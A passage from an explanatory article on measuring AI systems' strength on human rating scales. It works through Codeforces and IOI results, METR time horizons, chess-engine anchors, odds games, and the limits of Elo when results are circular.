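where 705 is 350² × (ln 10/400). The solution is about 2027, at which the program should have solved 6.25 problems and the right-hand side is 0.75. The standard error is about 126 points, compared with 136 without the prior. A prior can therefore pull a rating down by nearly 80 points after twelve problems.

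Zheng and colleagues point out that pass rates alone can mislead. OpenAI's o4-mini-high (o4-mini at its highest reasoning setting) solved 75% of the problems that call for the "two pointers" technique but only 37% of those that call for a data structure called a segment tree. The segment-tree problems were harder, however, with an average difficulty of 2629 against 1777, so the model's rating was higher on them (2495) than on the two-pointers problems (1923).

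They also write that a model that mostly solves easy problems gets a lower rating than one that solves harder problems at the same pass rate. This is true only if the two models attempted different problems. On a shared set, their formula gives equal ratings to models with equal total scores.

### A rating from a place in the standings

The other procedure works from the system's rank in a contest. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Solvita*, had AI systems attempt 12 Codeforces rounds within the official time limits and inserted each system into the final standings. Contestants in a round rank by the number of problems they solve, and ties go to the one with the lower penalty, which grows with time and failed submissions. The system's rating is the one at which the expected number of people finishing above it equals the actual number:

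people above = Σ 1 / (1 + 10^((r − R_i)/400))

Here R_i is the rating of contestant i, and the sum runs over all the human contestants. If five people rated 1400, 1600, 1800, 2000 and 2200 enter and a system finishes third, two people are above it. The sum is 2.5 at a rating of 1800 and falls to 2 at about 1912, which is the system's rating for that contest. A second-place finish would give a rating of about 2161. Li and colleagues average these estimates over the rounds.

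A system that finishes first has no finite rating, because the sum never reaches zero. Li and colleagues search for the rating within a fixed range, for example −500 to 5000. With that range, a win would count as 5000. If a system otherwise performs at 2700, one win in 12 rounds would raise its average by about 190 points.

Estimates near the top are unstable even when the system doesn't win. Some of the rounds were "Div. 2" contests, which are for people rated up to about 1900 or 2100. In a field of 5,000 people all rated 1500, a system that finished behind ten people would be rated 2579, behind two people 2859, and behind one person 2980. These estimates depend on the far end of the logistic curve, where one lucky contestant can change the result by more than 100 points. A stronger field would give a more reliable estimate for a strong system.

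Finishing quickly improves a system's place in the standings, but a list of solved and unsolved problems doesn't record time. According to Zheng and colleagues, some technical reports assume that a model types infinitely fast, which adds 200 to 300 points to its rating.

### Why o4-mini had ratings of 2116 and 2719

In April 2025 OpenAI announced Codeforces ratings above 2700 for its o3 and o4-mini models, which would put them in the top 0.1% of participants. Two months later, Zheng and colleagues rated o4-mini-high at 2116, in the top 1.5%. The two o4-mini ratings differ by 603 points, which corresponds to odds of about 32 to 1 that the higher-rated contestant finishes ahead of the lower-rated one.

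One difference between OpenAI's rating of 2719 for o4-mini and the rating of 2116 is that OpenAI's allowed several attempts per problem instead of one. When Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of extra attempts on o4-mini at its medium reasoning setting, its rating rose from 1793 with one attempt to 2334 with ten.

We can check whether a rise of 541 points is plausible. If every attempt at a problem is an independent draw with the same chance of success, and the problems are spread evenly over the whole range of difficulty, then k attempts raise the rating by

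(400 / ln 10) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(k − 1))

For ten attempts this is 491 points, so the measured gain is about what independent attempts would produce. Zheng and colleagues say the rating converges by ten attempts, but it may only be rising slowly, since under the formula an eleventh attempt would add another 17 points.

The other main difference was tools. OpenAI's model had a terminal, where it could compile its program, run the sample inputs, and compare its answers with those of a slow but simple program. Without a terminal, o4-mini-high made unusually many compilation errors. Zheng and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap of roughly 400 points (from 2334 to 2719) to tools. This probably overstates the effect of tools, because 2334 is the rating at medium reasoning effort, which was 323 points below high effort when each had one attempt.

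A model's rating also depends on which contests are used. With the same method, o4-mini-high was rated 2235 on Codeforces' educational rounds, which emphasise textbook techniques, and 1840 on rounds open to everyone. Its rating also fell from above 2300 to around 1900 in more recent contests, and that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by nearly 600 points. Zheng and colleagues suggest that problem setters may have started choosing problems that are hard for models, to deter contestants from cheating with AI, or that the style of the contests may have changed.

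Contamination, where a model has trained on the test problems or their solutions, would produce the same pattern. Zheng and colleagues tried to rule it out by collecting problems as they appeared. Pan and colleagues cite an earlier finding that GPT-4 did significantly worse on Codeforces problems released after 2022, which suggests it may have memorised older ones.

Neither the 2116 nor the 2719 rating was measured under the conditions human contestants face. People can compile and test their programs, which Zheng and colleagues did not allow. People can also submit repeatedly, but they are penalized for wrong submissions, so extra attempts without penalties give the model an unfair advantage. The rating most comparable to human ratings would come from a live round with a terminal, no internet, and the usual penalties, and would probably fall between the two figures.

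### Newer Codeforces figures

Li and colleagues came closer to those conditions. They tested three models from the first half of 2026, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both alone and inside their Solvita framework. In Solvita, four cooperating agents plan a solution, write it, build tests for it and try to break it.

| System | Rating | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini, medium setting | 1793 | One attempt, no tools |
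| o4-mini-high | 2116 | One attempt, no tools |
| o4-mini, medium setting | 2334 | Ten attempts, no tools |
| o4-mini, OpenAI's figure | 2719 | Several attempts, terminal |
| Three 2026 models alone | 2700–2850 | Official time limit, place in standings |
| The same models in Solvita | 3000 or more | Official time limit, place in standings |

Codeforces calls anyone rated 3000 or more a Legendary Grandmaster, though the best human competitors are rated several hundred points higher. Adding the Solvita framework to a model raised its rating by at least 150 points, and Li and colleagues conclude that the step from the high 2000s to 3000 comes from the framework rather than the model. A rating claim should therefore name the framework as well as the model.

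I would not rely on the exact figures, because of the problem with easy fields and because of possible contamination. Li and colleagues describe the rounds, numbered 952 to 963, as later than the models' training data, but Codeforces held them in mid-2024, so models released in 2026 may well have trained on the problems. That would inflate the models' ratings, both alone and in Solvita.

### Uneven profiles

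Zheng and colleagues found that people's ratings are fairly consistent across problem types, while models' ratings vary much more. o4-mini-high was above grandmaster level (2400) only on combinatorics, segment trees and dynamic programming. Its rating was around 1500 on interactive problems, in which the program exchanges messages with the judge. Most models were below 1500 on problem types that depend on spotting an unexpected insight, such as game theory.

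o4-mini-high's rating varies by problem type, which breaks the assumption that a problem is equally hard for everyone with the same rating. Test designers use the term differential item functioning when an item is easier for one group than for another group of equal ability. o4-mini-high has an overall rating of 2116, but based on its ratings for each type, it would have a 50% chance of solving a segment-tree problem rated 2495, while a person rated 2116 would have about a 10% chance. On a two-pointers problem rated 2116, the person would have a 50% chance and the model about 25%.

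One likely reason is that difficulty ratings reflect everything that makes a problem hard for people, including the need to write long, error-prone code. Segment trees follow well-known templates, which models reproduce easily. Zheng and colleagues compared 125 failed submissions by OpenAI's o3-mini with 125 by people of similar rating. The model made 25 fewer implementation errors than the people did, but 34 more errors in the logic of the algorithm.

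The same unevenness appears across difficulty levels. o4-mini-high solved 83% of the easy problems (rated up to 2000), 54% of the medium ones (2000 to 3000) and none of the hard ones. If the problems in each group were spread evenly by rating, a person rated 2116 would be expected to solve more than 90% of the easy ones but only about 19% of the medium ones.

A model's overall rating therefore depends on the mix of problem types. A benchmark with more segment-tree problems would have given o4-mini-high a higher rating. Reporting a rating for each type, as Zheng and colleagues do, avoids this, but those ratings are less precise. Even if the two-pointers rating used all 22 problems of that type in the benchmark, its standard error would be at least 74 points. The 572-point gap between the two-pointers and segment-tree ratings is still far too large to be chance.

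*Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025), a benchmark from Huawei, found a similar split between contests. On one attempt, o4-mini-high solved 25% of problems from the ICPC World Finals but only 6% of those from the IOI. Huawei's researchers suspect that models had trained mostly on problems with ordinary input and output, while IOI programs usually have to interact with the judge's code. The IOI problems may also be harder, and we can't separate the two explanations without a common difficulty scale. But the researchers also found that the best models reached medal level in the ICPC and fell short of human medallists in the IOI, which supports their explanation.

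### The IOI in 2026

*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports that an NVIDIA system scored 535.4 out of 600 on the problems of the 2026 IOI. The system was run during the contest, before the problems were public. The best human contestant scored 498.27, and the gold medal threshold was 361.12. Ficek and colleagues believe this was the first time an AI system outscored the top human on an IOI problem set.

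The system had the same two five-hour sessions as the contestants, the same ban on internet access, and the same limit of 50 submissions per problem. It was not an official entrant, and the IOI did not supervise the run. It used up to 760 high-end graphics processors, which allowed it to generate as many as 1,800 candidate programs for each problem and submit the 50 most promising. Ficek and colleagues say they are comparing whole systems under equal limits on time and submissions, not with equal resources.

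Five later runs with a more general version averaged 521.7 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, so the system would usually, but not always, have come first that year. The IOI is for school students, so beating its winner doesn't show that the system is better than the world's best programmers, many of whom are adults.

The result is hard to turn into a rating because finishing above everyone gives only a lower bound, and the 37-point margin is a difference in marks, not in strength. Marks also can't be compared between years. The gold threshold fell from 438.3 in 2025 to 361.12 in 2026, so the 2026 problems were probably harder for people. Difficulty ratings for the IOI's problems and subtasks would put the two contests on one scale.

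Scores on LiveCodeBench Pro have also risen quickly. In 2025, o4-mini-high solved none of the hard problems, and Pan and colleagues report that the later GPT-5-high solved 5.9% of them. In Ficek and colleagues' tests, GLM-5.2 solved 83.8% of the benchmark's problems with one attempt at each. As models come to solve nearly all the problems, their scores will no longer distinguish them.

### Human time as difficulty

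Most work has no contest, and so no official difficulty ratings. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation METR, instead measures difficulty by the time skilled people need. Its 170 tasks took people from one second to 30 hours and include picking out a shell script from a list of files, fixing a bug in a molecular simulation, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies.

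For each AI agent they fitted the curve

p = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

where p is the chance of success, t is the time people need for the task, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The fit finds two numbers for each agent. The first, h, is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, which METR calls its 50% time horizon. The second, β, is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The difficulty of a task is the logarithm of the time it takes people, and the agent's ability is the logarithm of its horizon.

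OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. The models' 50% horizons were four to six times as long as their 80% horizons. If the ratio for o3 was five, β is about 0.86, and o3 would succeed at 80% of 22-minute tasks, half of 110-minute tasks and 20% of tasks that take people about nine hours. Doubling the length of a task would then make it about 104 points harder on the chess scale.

Kwa and colleagues' model differs from a standard rating model in two ways. First, each agent has its own slope, so one agent can have a longer 50% horizon than another but a shorter 80% horizon. In item response theory, slopes usually belong to the questions. Second, the difficulties come from human times, not from anyone's success rate. Kwa and colleagues note that item response theory would learn difficulties from the agents' results.

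The times came from more than 800 human attempts, which METR calls baselines, totalling 2,529 hours. Most participants had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and they averaged about five years of relevant experience. For 21 tasks, researchers estimated the time instead. The time for a task is the geometric mean over successful attempts, and only 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. A task that takes successful people two hours therefore counts as equally hard whether everyone completes it or half of them fail.

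A horizon of 110 minutes means that the agent completes half of the tasks that take successful people that long. It is therefore not a percentile, and it doesn't mean that the agent is as reliable as people on those tasks. To place the agent among people, we would also need to know how often people succeed at tasks of each length.

The horizon also depends on whose completion times it is based on. On a small set of METR's own software issues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, and the AI agents' results fitted the contractors' times but not the maintainers'. If that ratio held for all the tasks, a horizon of 110 minutes against contractors would be 6 to 22 minutes against maintainers.

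The forum post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* bases an AI's horizon on where its success curve crosses the human one. In the post's sensitivity analysis, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 would be only 35.9 minutes if well-motivated people could do about twice as well as METR's participants on the longest tasks. When the two curves are nearly parallel, small errors in the human data move the crossing point a long way. METR's own 50% horizon is much less sensitive to such errors, because halving every human time only halves it.

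Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for AI, which is another example of differential item functioning. Choosing a different set of tasks therefore tends to raise or lower the horizons of all models together. For this reason, Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the rate at which horizons grow than in the horizon of any one model.

The obvious improvement is to let each task have a separate difficulty for AI. METR's task suite has since grown to about 230 tasks, and METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) concludes that the effect of this change is unclear but relatively unlikely to move the results outside their existing confidence intervals. Another forum post, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, refitted the data with a Bayesian item response model. It found a similar overall growth rate but argued that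 METR's 80% horizons are off by a factor of about ten. If so, a 50% horizon is a safer basis for comparing systems than a claim about which tasks they can do reliably.

### Rating tasks, models and people together

*AGI-Elo* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) estimates difficulty and ability together. Every test case and every agent begins with Glicko's default rating and uncertainty. Each agent then "plays" each test case, and Glicko's formulas update both ratings. Agents play only test cases, so two agents, or two test cases, can be compared only indirectly.

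They applied the method to six datasets, covering image classification, object detection, general knowledge, programming, road-user motion prediction, and car route planning. Each had 7 to 20 agents. They also estimated how far the best agent was from a hypothetical agent with a 50% chance of succeeding on the hardest test case. For the best AI systems, the gap was 233 to 387 points.

Only the route-planning dataset included a human, an expert driver. The driver was 20.7 points below the imaginary agent and the best AI system was 232.5 points below, so the driver was about 212 points ahead of the best AI system. By the usual formula, the driver would have an expected score of 77% in a direct comparison.

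We can't tell from one expert where the AI system stands among drivers, because we don't know how far the expert is from an average driver. The other six agents were all programs, so the difficulty rating of a traffic situation mostly reflects how hard it was for programs. A situation that every program fails but any human driver can handle would get a high difficulty rating. That would raise the expert's rating but might not be a good measure of the expert's skill compared with other people's.

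Sun and colleagues report that the agents rank in almost the same order by rating as by average score, with correlations above 0.998. This is weak evidence for the method, because a rating model of this kind should rank agents almost exactly by total score when every agent attempts every test case. A more informative check compared actual and predicted scores within bands of test cases of similar difficulty, and found that they differed by 0.02 to 0.07 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. But the predictions seem to have been tested on the same results that produced the ratings, and a test on other results would be more convincing.

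The method would work just as well with many human agents. If several dozen drivers of known and varied skill attempted the same traffic situations, their results would measure how difficult each situation is for people, and an AI system's rating would then place it among the drivers. Programming contests already have these difficulty measurements for thousands of problems, because contestants produce the results every week.

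## Linking through chess engines, and rating systems above the best human

Chess engines, programs that search for the best move, can stand in for human opponents much as rated problems do. An engine can play at a steady strength at any hour for almost nothing. Once someone has worked out its rating among people, researchers can test an AI system against it without recruiting human players. The engine is then an anchor, a player or program with a fixed, known rating that ties new ratings to an existing scale.

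Rating an AI system through a chess engine takes three steps. People get ratings by playing one another on a server, the engine gets one from games against those people, and the AI system gets one from games against the engine. An error in the engine's rating carries over to the AI system's rating, and more games between the two do not remove it.

### The three links in LLM CHESS

Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Chess*, tested language models against Dragon, a chess engine with 25 skill levels from the makers of Komodo. Its makers estimated in 2020 that level 1 plays at about 250 on the chess.com rating scale and that each further level adds 125 points. The researchers estimated the models' ratings by maximum likelihood. The highest rating, 758, went to OpenAI's o3 at its low reasoning setting. The average chess.com user is rated 611, so o3 would be expected to score about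 70% against a player with that rating.

The average of 611 covers 63 million accounts, probably including many from people who played a little and left. Compared with active players only, o3 might look worse.

The link from the server to the engine is weaker. Chess.com's ratings may have shifted since 2020, and steps of exactly 125 points look like a rule of thumb. The researchers also added 35 points to every model's rating because the models always played Black. That correction comes from Sonas's analysis of FIDE games, but White's advantage between equally rated Lichess players is 10 points or less. For players rated around 600, 35 points is probably too much.

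Against level 5, which had an assigned rating of 750, o3 scored 71.9%, implying a rating of 913. Against level 10 (1375), it scored 3.0%, implying 771. With about 30 games at each level, chance could easily explain the difference. But both figures are above 723, o3's overall rating before the 35 points were added. Since Elo's rule makes the expected total score equal the actual total, o3 must have done worse than predicted against levels 1 to 4. This may be partly because Kolasani and colleagues counted timeouts and similar failures as losses, even against opponents a model would normally beat, in which case the 758 rating partly measures reliability.

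Small changes to the set-up can affect a model's score as much as the opponent does. Against a player that moved at random, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 73% when it had to request the board and the list of legal moves, and 97% when the prompt included both. The difference is about 410 rating points, with a standard error of about 190.

Developers who rate their own systems can make larger mistakes. Acher and Jézéquel (2026), in *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, had coding agents write 34 chess engines in 17 programming languages. The agents rated their engines 200 to 1,100 points higher than the researchers did in a common test with five anchor engines. The agents had played too few games, with time limits too short for their engines to search to a reliable depth.

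### Adding up the errors

If the errors at the three links are independent, their squares add:

SE² = SE₁² + SE₂² + SE₃²

Suppose the standard errors are 50 points for the server ratings, 40 for the engine's level and 65 for the AI system's games. The combined standard error is about 91 points. Playing ten times as many games cuts the 65 to 21 but reduces the combined error only to 67. A paper that then reported only the error from the games would give a margin less than a third of the correct one.

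The sum leaves out a systematic problem, which is that weakened engines don't play like people. Many researchers use the lower skill levels of Stockfish, the leading open-source engine. *Mixture of Masters* (Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues, 2026) explains that these levels still search deeply but deliberately pick an inferior move some of the time. Such an opponent may lose a piece for nothing and then play several excellent moves, so a language model's score against it may poorly predict the model's score against people with the same rating.

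The ratings of these levels are uncertain too. Frisoni and colleagues give 1,320 for level 0 and 2,204 for level 5, and warn that the figures change with the hardware, version and time limit. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) quote an estimate of 1,350 to 1,440 for level 0.

### A grandmaster rating from 32 games

*Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, October 2026) introduced QUEEN, a small language model connected to a chess engine's neural network so that it can both choose moves and explain them. QUEEN was rated 2,697 on a scale anchored to Lichess, compared with 2,201 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2,071 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers put the median grandmaster's Lichess blitz rating at 2,730 and describe QUEEN as playing at the level of a typical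 grandmaster.

Each model played four games against each of eight engines, whose assigned ratings ran from 1,978 to 2,865. Under Elo's rule, a rating of 2,697 corresponds to about 22 points out of 32, and turning one loss into a win would add about 40 rating points. Ignoring draws, the standard error is about 83 points, so a 95% interval runs from about 2,535 to 2,859. That interval includes both the median grandmaster and the median international master (2,560), one title below. The test was short partly because a game with GPT-5.6 Sol often cost more than $15.

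QUEEN's lead over the other language models is much more certain. It rates 626 points above GPT-5.6 Sol, about five times the standard error of the gap. Both models played the same engines, so an error that shifted all eight anchors equally would not change the gap, though it would move both models relative to human players.

QUEEN's rating rose from 1,782 to 2,697 over the seven rounds of training after its first version, but smaller differences in the paper may be noise. Each version played 32 games, so luck could account for the drop from 2,539 to 2,434 between two of the later rounds, or for the 138-point rise in the last round.

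### FIDE, Lichess and chess.com

o3's rating of 758 is on a chess.com scale and GPT-5.6 Sol's 2,071 is on a Lichess scale, so the 1,313-point difference means very little as a measure of progress.

| Rating | Scale | Whose rating it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 611 | chess.com | Average user |
| 1,550 | Lichess, bullet (very fast games) | A program ahead of 48.5% of players |
| 2,500 | FIDE | Minimum a player must reach for the grandmaster title |
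| 2,730 | Lichess, blitz | Median grandmaster |
| 2,839 | FIDE, classical | Magnus Carlsen, September 2025 |
| 2,940 | Lichess, almost all games against bots | Stockfish 16 with 1.5 seconds per position |
| About 3,600 | Engine rating lists | The strongest engines |

FIDE rates people who play tournaments in person. Lichess and chess.com rate anyone with an account, and each site has its own starting ratings. A typical Lichess bullet player is rated about 1,550, while the chess.com average is more than 900 points lower. The two sites' typical users may differ somewhat in skill, but most of the gap probably comes from different rating conventions.

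The gap between Lichess and FIDE ratings is smaller near the top. A FIDE rating of 2,697 would put QUEEN among the hundred best players in the world, but the same rating on Lichess is slightly below the median grandmaster's.

Researchers can convert between rating scales by fitting a curve to players rated on both, but those players are keener than most, and the conversion varies with playing level and time control. Scales are also easy to mix up. Kolasani and colleagues give 2839 as Carlsen's chess.com rating and treat it as the upper end of that scale, but the number probably came from FIDE's list, since Mészáros and colleagues give it as his classical rating.

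### One program with two Lichess ratings

A program's Lichess rating can also differ depending on whether it plays people or other programs. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind program that chooses moves without searching ahead, using a network trained to predict Stockfish's evaluations of positions. It reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2,895 in 174 games against people. When it also accepted games from other programs, which made up more than 95% of its opponents, it reached only 2,299 in 228 games. On Lichess's scale, the first rating is 165 points above the median grandmaster, and the second is 171 points below the median FIDE Master, a lesser title.

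Ruoss and colleagues offer three explanations. First, people resign in hopeless positions while bots play on, and the program sometimes fails to win from a winning position. Second, few people on Lichess play bots, so the two groups' ratings may not be on the same scale. Third, the program makes occasional tactical mistakes that bots may exploit more reliably than people do.

The paper's table supports the second explanation. Stockfish 16 with 1.5 seconds per position got a Lichess rating of 2,940 against bots. If that were on the same scale as human ratings, the median grandmaster would be expected to score 23% against it, and no grandmaster comes close to that against Stockfish. Bot ratings therefore seem to be far too low compared with people's, at least at the top. Researchers could test this by having several different engines play against both bots and people. If all of them were rated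 about 600 points higher against people, the difference would come from the rating scales, but if only the searchless program were, it would come from that program's style of play.

The program rated 2,895 also had a little help from Stockfish. When its five best moves all had a predicted win chance above 99%, it checked its evaluation against Stockfish's, and if the two agreed, it played Stockfish's choice among those moves.

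The anchoring problem affects QUEEN too. Bhaskar and colleagues linked their scale to Lichess using the known strength of networks from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine. If those strengths come from games against bots, the comparison with the median grandmaster could be off by hundreds of points, probably making QUEEN look weaker than it is.

Mészáros and colleagues found a different mismatch. They trained a similar program on standard chess, then had it play Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions. Its Lichess ratings were almost equal, at 1,550 in standard bullet and 1,571 in Chess960. But in matches against weakened versions of Stockfish, it was 115 points above level 2 in standard chess and 124 points below it in Chess960. They suggest that Stockfish searches equally well from any starting position, while people can no longer rely on memorised openings. On that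 explanation, the program and its human opponents both played worse at Chess960, so its rating among them hardly moved. However, the mix of opponents also changed, with people playing 14% of the bullet games and 57% of the Chess960 games.

### Can ratings from different papers be compared?

Frisoni and colleagues reviewed 13 papers on chess language models. Eight gave no estimate of playing strength and tested things such as puzzle solving instead. Among the five that did, no two used the same combination of rating system, type of opponent and number of games. Many left out details needed to repeat the test, such as the hardware or how they anchored the scale. Frisoni and colleagues conclude that the ratings cannot be fairly compared with one another or with ratings on Lichess and chess.com.

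Only Ruoss and colleagues had rated a model in games against people. Frisoni and colleagues call this method the gold standard, but add that people willing to challenge an unknown bot on Lichess may not be typical players. As with other volunteers, this does little to distort a rating unless many of them are trying to trick the bot.

One of the five papers rated its model through 1,000 games against DeepMind's searchless program, enough to measure the gap between the two very precisely. Converting that gap into a rating among people still requires choosing between 2,299 and 2,895 as the rating of DeepMind's program.

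A common test would fix most of these problems. It would need a published set of engines with fixed versions, hardware and search limits, and several human players at each level of strength who had played those engines.

### Winning every game

Saturation occurs when a system wins or loses nearly every game against an anchor. The results then bound the system's rating on only one side, even if the anchor's own rating is exact.

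Suppose a program wins all 100 of its games against players with a rating of 2,500. A perfect record gives no finite estimate, but we can still ask which ratings the results make implausible. If p is the chance of winning one game, the chance of winning all 100 is p¹⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 0.05^(1/100) = 0.9705

400 × log₁₀(0.9705 / 0.0295) = 607

At 95% confidence, the program is at least 607 points stronger than its opponents, so its rating is at least 3,107, though it could equally be 4,000.

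| Games played, all won | Minimum rating advantage at 95% confidence |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 183 |
| 100 | 607 |
| 1,000 | 1,009 |
| 10,000 | 1,409 |

Each further 400 points in the rating gap multiplies the number of games needed to expect one loss by about ten. A single loss would make the estimate finite but fragile. With 99 wins in 100 games, the estimate is 798 points above the opponents, and a second loss in those 100 games would lower it to 676.

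Ratings are also unreliable for systems that lose every game. In Bhaskar and colleagues' test, a small chess-trained language model called C1-4B lost all 32 games, and the paper lists its rating as 514, with an asterisk. Two stripped-down versions of QUEEN have the same rating, so the number comes from the rating method and not from any difference in play. A program rated about 1,800 would have a 5% chance of losing all 32 games to these opponents, so the results show only that C1-4B's rating is probably below 1,800.

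Puzzles were more informative here. The first version of QUEEN avoided a mistake on its first move in 73.9% of a set of tactical positions, while the two stripped-down versions did so in 9.7% and 1.3%.

### How engine lists reach 3,600

The best engines are now so much stronger than people that they would score close to 100% against even the top players. If an engine is rated 3,600 and Carlsen 2,839, the usual formula predicts that he would score 1.2 points in 100 games, while Elo's original normal curve predicts about 0.4. It would take hundreds of games to tell which prediction is more accurate, and the results would still be little help in deciding whether the engine's rating should be 3,600 or 3,800.

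Volunteers who maintain lists such as the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL) avoid this by having engines play only other engines. Each engine plays others of similar strength, so the games are informative, and fitting all the results together puts the engines on one scale. An engine that scores 76% against another is rated 200 points above it, and four such steps go from 2,800 to 3,600. The scale's link to human ratings dates from when engines still lost to strong human players.

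The random error in such a chain is small. With about 1,650 games and no draws, the estimate of a 200-point step has a standard error of 10 points, and four independent steps have a combined standard error of 20. Differences in scale are a larger worry. If a gap of 100 points between engines corresponds to 90 or 110 points between people, an engine 800 points above the last human anchor is misplaced by 80 points. Playing more engine games cannot reveal this error, because those games contain no information about people.

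Draws compress the ratings at the top of these lists. Suppose the better of two engines wins 10 games out of 100 and draws the other 90. Its score is 55%, which is a rating advantage of only 35 points. Testers therefore often start games from openings that favor one side and have each engine play both sides. If the better engine then won 40 games, drew 50 and lost 10, it would be 108 points ahead. The change of openings would have tripled the rating gap between the same two engines. A rating of 3,600 therefore depends on the opening positions as well as the hardware and time limit.

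### Giving the human a head start

Odds games make contests between people and engines informative again. The stronger side starts without a pawn, a knight or its queen, and testers increase the handicap until the results are close to even. If p is one side's expected score, p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an even game, compared with about 0.012 for Carlsen against a 3,600-rated engine. One even odds game therefore gives about as much information for estimating strength as twenty ordinary games.

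The developers of Leela Chess Zero have taken odds play furthest, training versions of the engine to play without a piece and letting people challenge them on Lichess. The version that starts without a knight has beaten grandmasters in fast games, although a grandmaster with an extra knight would nearly always beat another grandmaster.

Converting such a result into an ordinary rating requires another link, the value of the handicap in rating points. If an engine that starts without one of its knights scores 50% against people rated 2,600, its rating in ordinary games is 2,600 plus the value of a knight. Testers can estimate that value by finding how far apart two people's ratings must be for a knight to make their game even. But strong players turn an extra knight into a win much more reliably than beginners do, so the value grows with skill, and there are no people at the engine's level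 to measure it with.

An engine trained for odds games also learns to avoid exchanges and set traps, which may work much better against people than against engines. Odds results are best for tracking progress. If last year's engine played evenly with a group of players after giving up a pawn, and this year's plays evenly with the same players at the same speed after giving up a knight, people can directly observe how much the engine has improved.

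In Go, the weaker player can place extra stones on the board before play begins, and the amateur ranking system is built around this handicap, with a difference of one rank meant to equal about one stone. In January 2018 Tencent's program Fine Art beat Ke Jie after giving him two stones. AlphaGo had beaten him 3–0 the year before. One game doesn't measure the gap, but a win with a handicap is much better evidence of superiority than another win on equal terms. A stone, like a knight in chess, is worth more rating points between strong players than between weak ones.

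Another approach is to weaken the engine instead of strengthening the human. People can play a version that examines only a few positions per move, and stronger versions can then be linked to it step by step. Testers must measure every step, because the gain from one doesn't reliably predict the gain from the next. Among the anchors in Bhaskar and colleagues' test, Stockfish gained only 107 points when its limit rose from 10 positions to 100, but 512 when it rose from 100 to 1,000.

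### Is there a ceiling near 4,000?

Friedel (2026), a co-founder of the chess company ChessBase, argues in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* that no player or program will ever be rated much above 4,000. The argument starts from the widely held belief that chess is a draw if both sides play perfectly. An engine strong enough to hold the draw from any position it reaches cannot lose, however much computing power its opponent has. Better play then brings no more wins, so ratings stop rising.

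If chess is a draw with perfect play, the argument for some ceiling on ratings is sound. A perfect player can gain rating points only from opponents' mistakes, so its lead over the best engines shrinks towards zero as they make fewer mistakes.

Friedel's figure of 4,000 is his own estimate and doesn't follow from the argument. To be 400 points above today's best engines, a perfect player would have to score 91% against them, which means winning about 82% of games if it never lost. Today's engines may make that many losing mistakes when an opponent sets them hard enough problems, but they often draw with one another, which gives some reason to doubt it. A perfect player that won half its games and drew the others would be only 191 points ahead, at about 3,800.

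A reader who commented on Friedel's article had reached a similar estimate of 3,800, or perhaps closer to 3,700. Around 2010, the reader had extrapolated from how the share of draws in computer games rose with longer time limits and higher ratings. This method at least uses data, though it extends the trend well beyond the engines of the time.

Perfect play also doesn't correspond to a single rating. In a drawn position, several moves may keep the draw. A perfect player that chose the one most likely to confuse its opponent would win more often, and so have a higher rating, than a perfect player that chose among them at random. The ceiling also depends on the starting positions. Lopsided openings produce more decisive games and wider rating gaps, so a rating list that uses them could have a higher ceiling.

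Ratings also depend on a game's rules, as Go shows. Under the usual scoring, White receives 6.5 or 7.5 extra points for moving second, and the half point rules out draws, so small differences in skill show up as wins. In 2017 DeepMind gave its program AlphaGo Zero a rating of 5,185 on a scale built largely from games between its own programs. That rating doesn't show whether AlphaGo Zero was closer to perfect play than a 3,600-rated chess engine is, because the two scales share no players and measure different games.

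## When results are circular

Every method so far describes a player's strength with one number. This cannot work in rock-paper-scissors, because a player who always chooses rock beats one who always chooses scissors, who beats one who always chooses paper, who beats the first. Few serious games are that extreme, but a program may do well against one style of play and badly against another, and then its rating depends on which styles its opponents use.

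Suppose the players rated 1800 at some game are a mix of attackers, who take risks early, and defenders, who wait for mistakes. The two groups score 50% against each other. A program scores 80% against the attackers and 30% against the defenders.

| Share of attackers among the program's opponents | Program's score | Program's rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 30% | 1653 |
| 10% | 35% | 1692 |
| 50% | 55% | 1835 |
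| 90% | 75% | 1991 |
| 100% | 80% | 2041 |

A tester who recruited equal numbers of attackers and defenders would report a rating of 1835, and one who recruited nine attackers for every defender would report 1991. Both calculations would be correct, yet a player rated 1991 should score 71% against a player rated 1835. With 1,000 games, the standard error of each estimate would fall to about 12 points, but the estimates would still be 156 points apart.

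### Cycles, and gaps that do not add up

Results are transitive if, whenever A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A also usually beats C. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) calls a game fully transitive if this holds for every three players, and fully cyclic if all the players fit into one loop in which each usually beats the next. In the example, defenders usually beat the program and the program usually beats attackers, so transitivity would require defenders to usually beat attackers, but they only break even. If attackers had any edge over defenders, the results would form a cycle.

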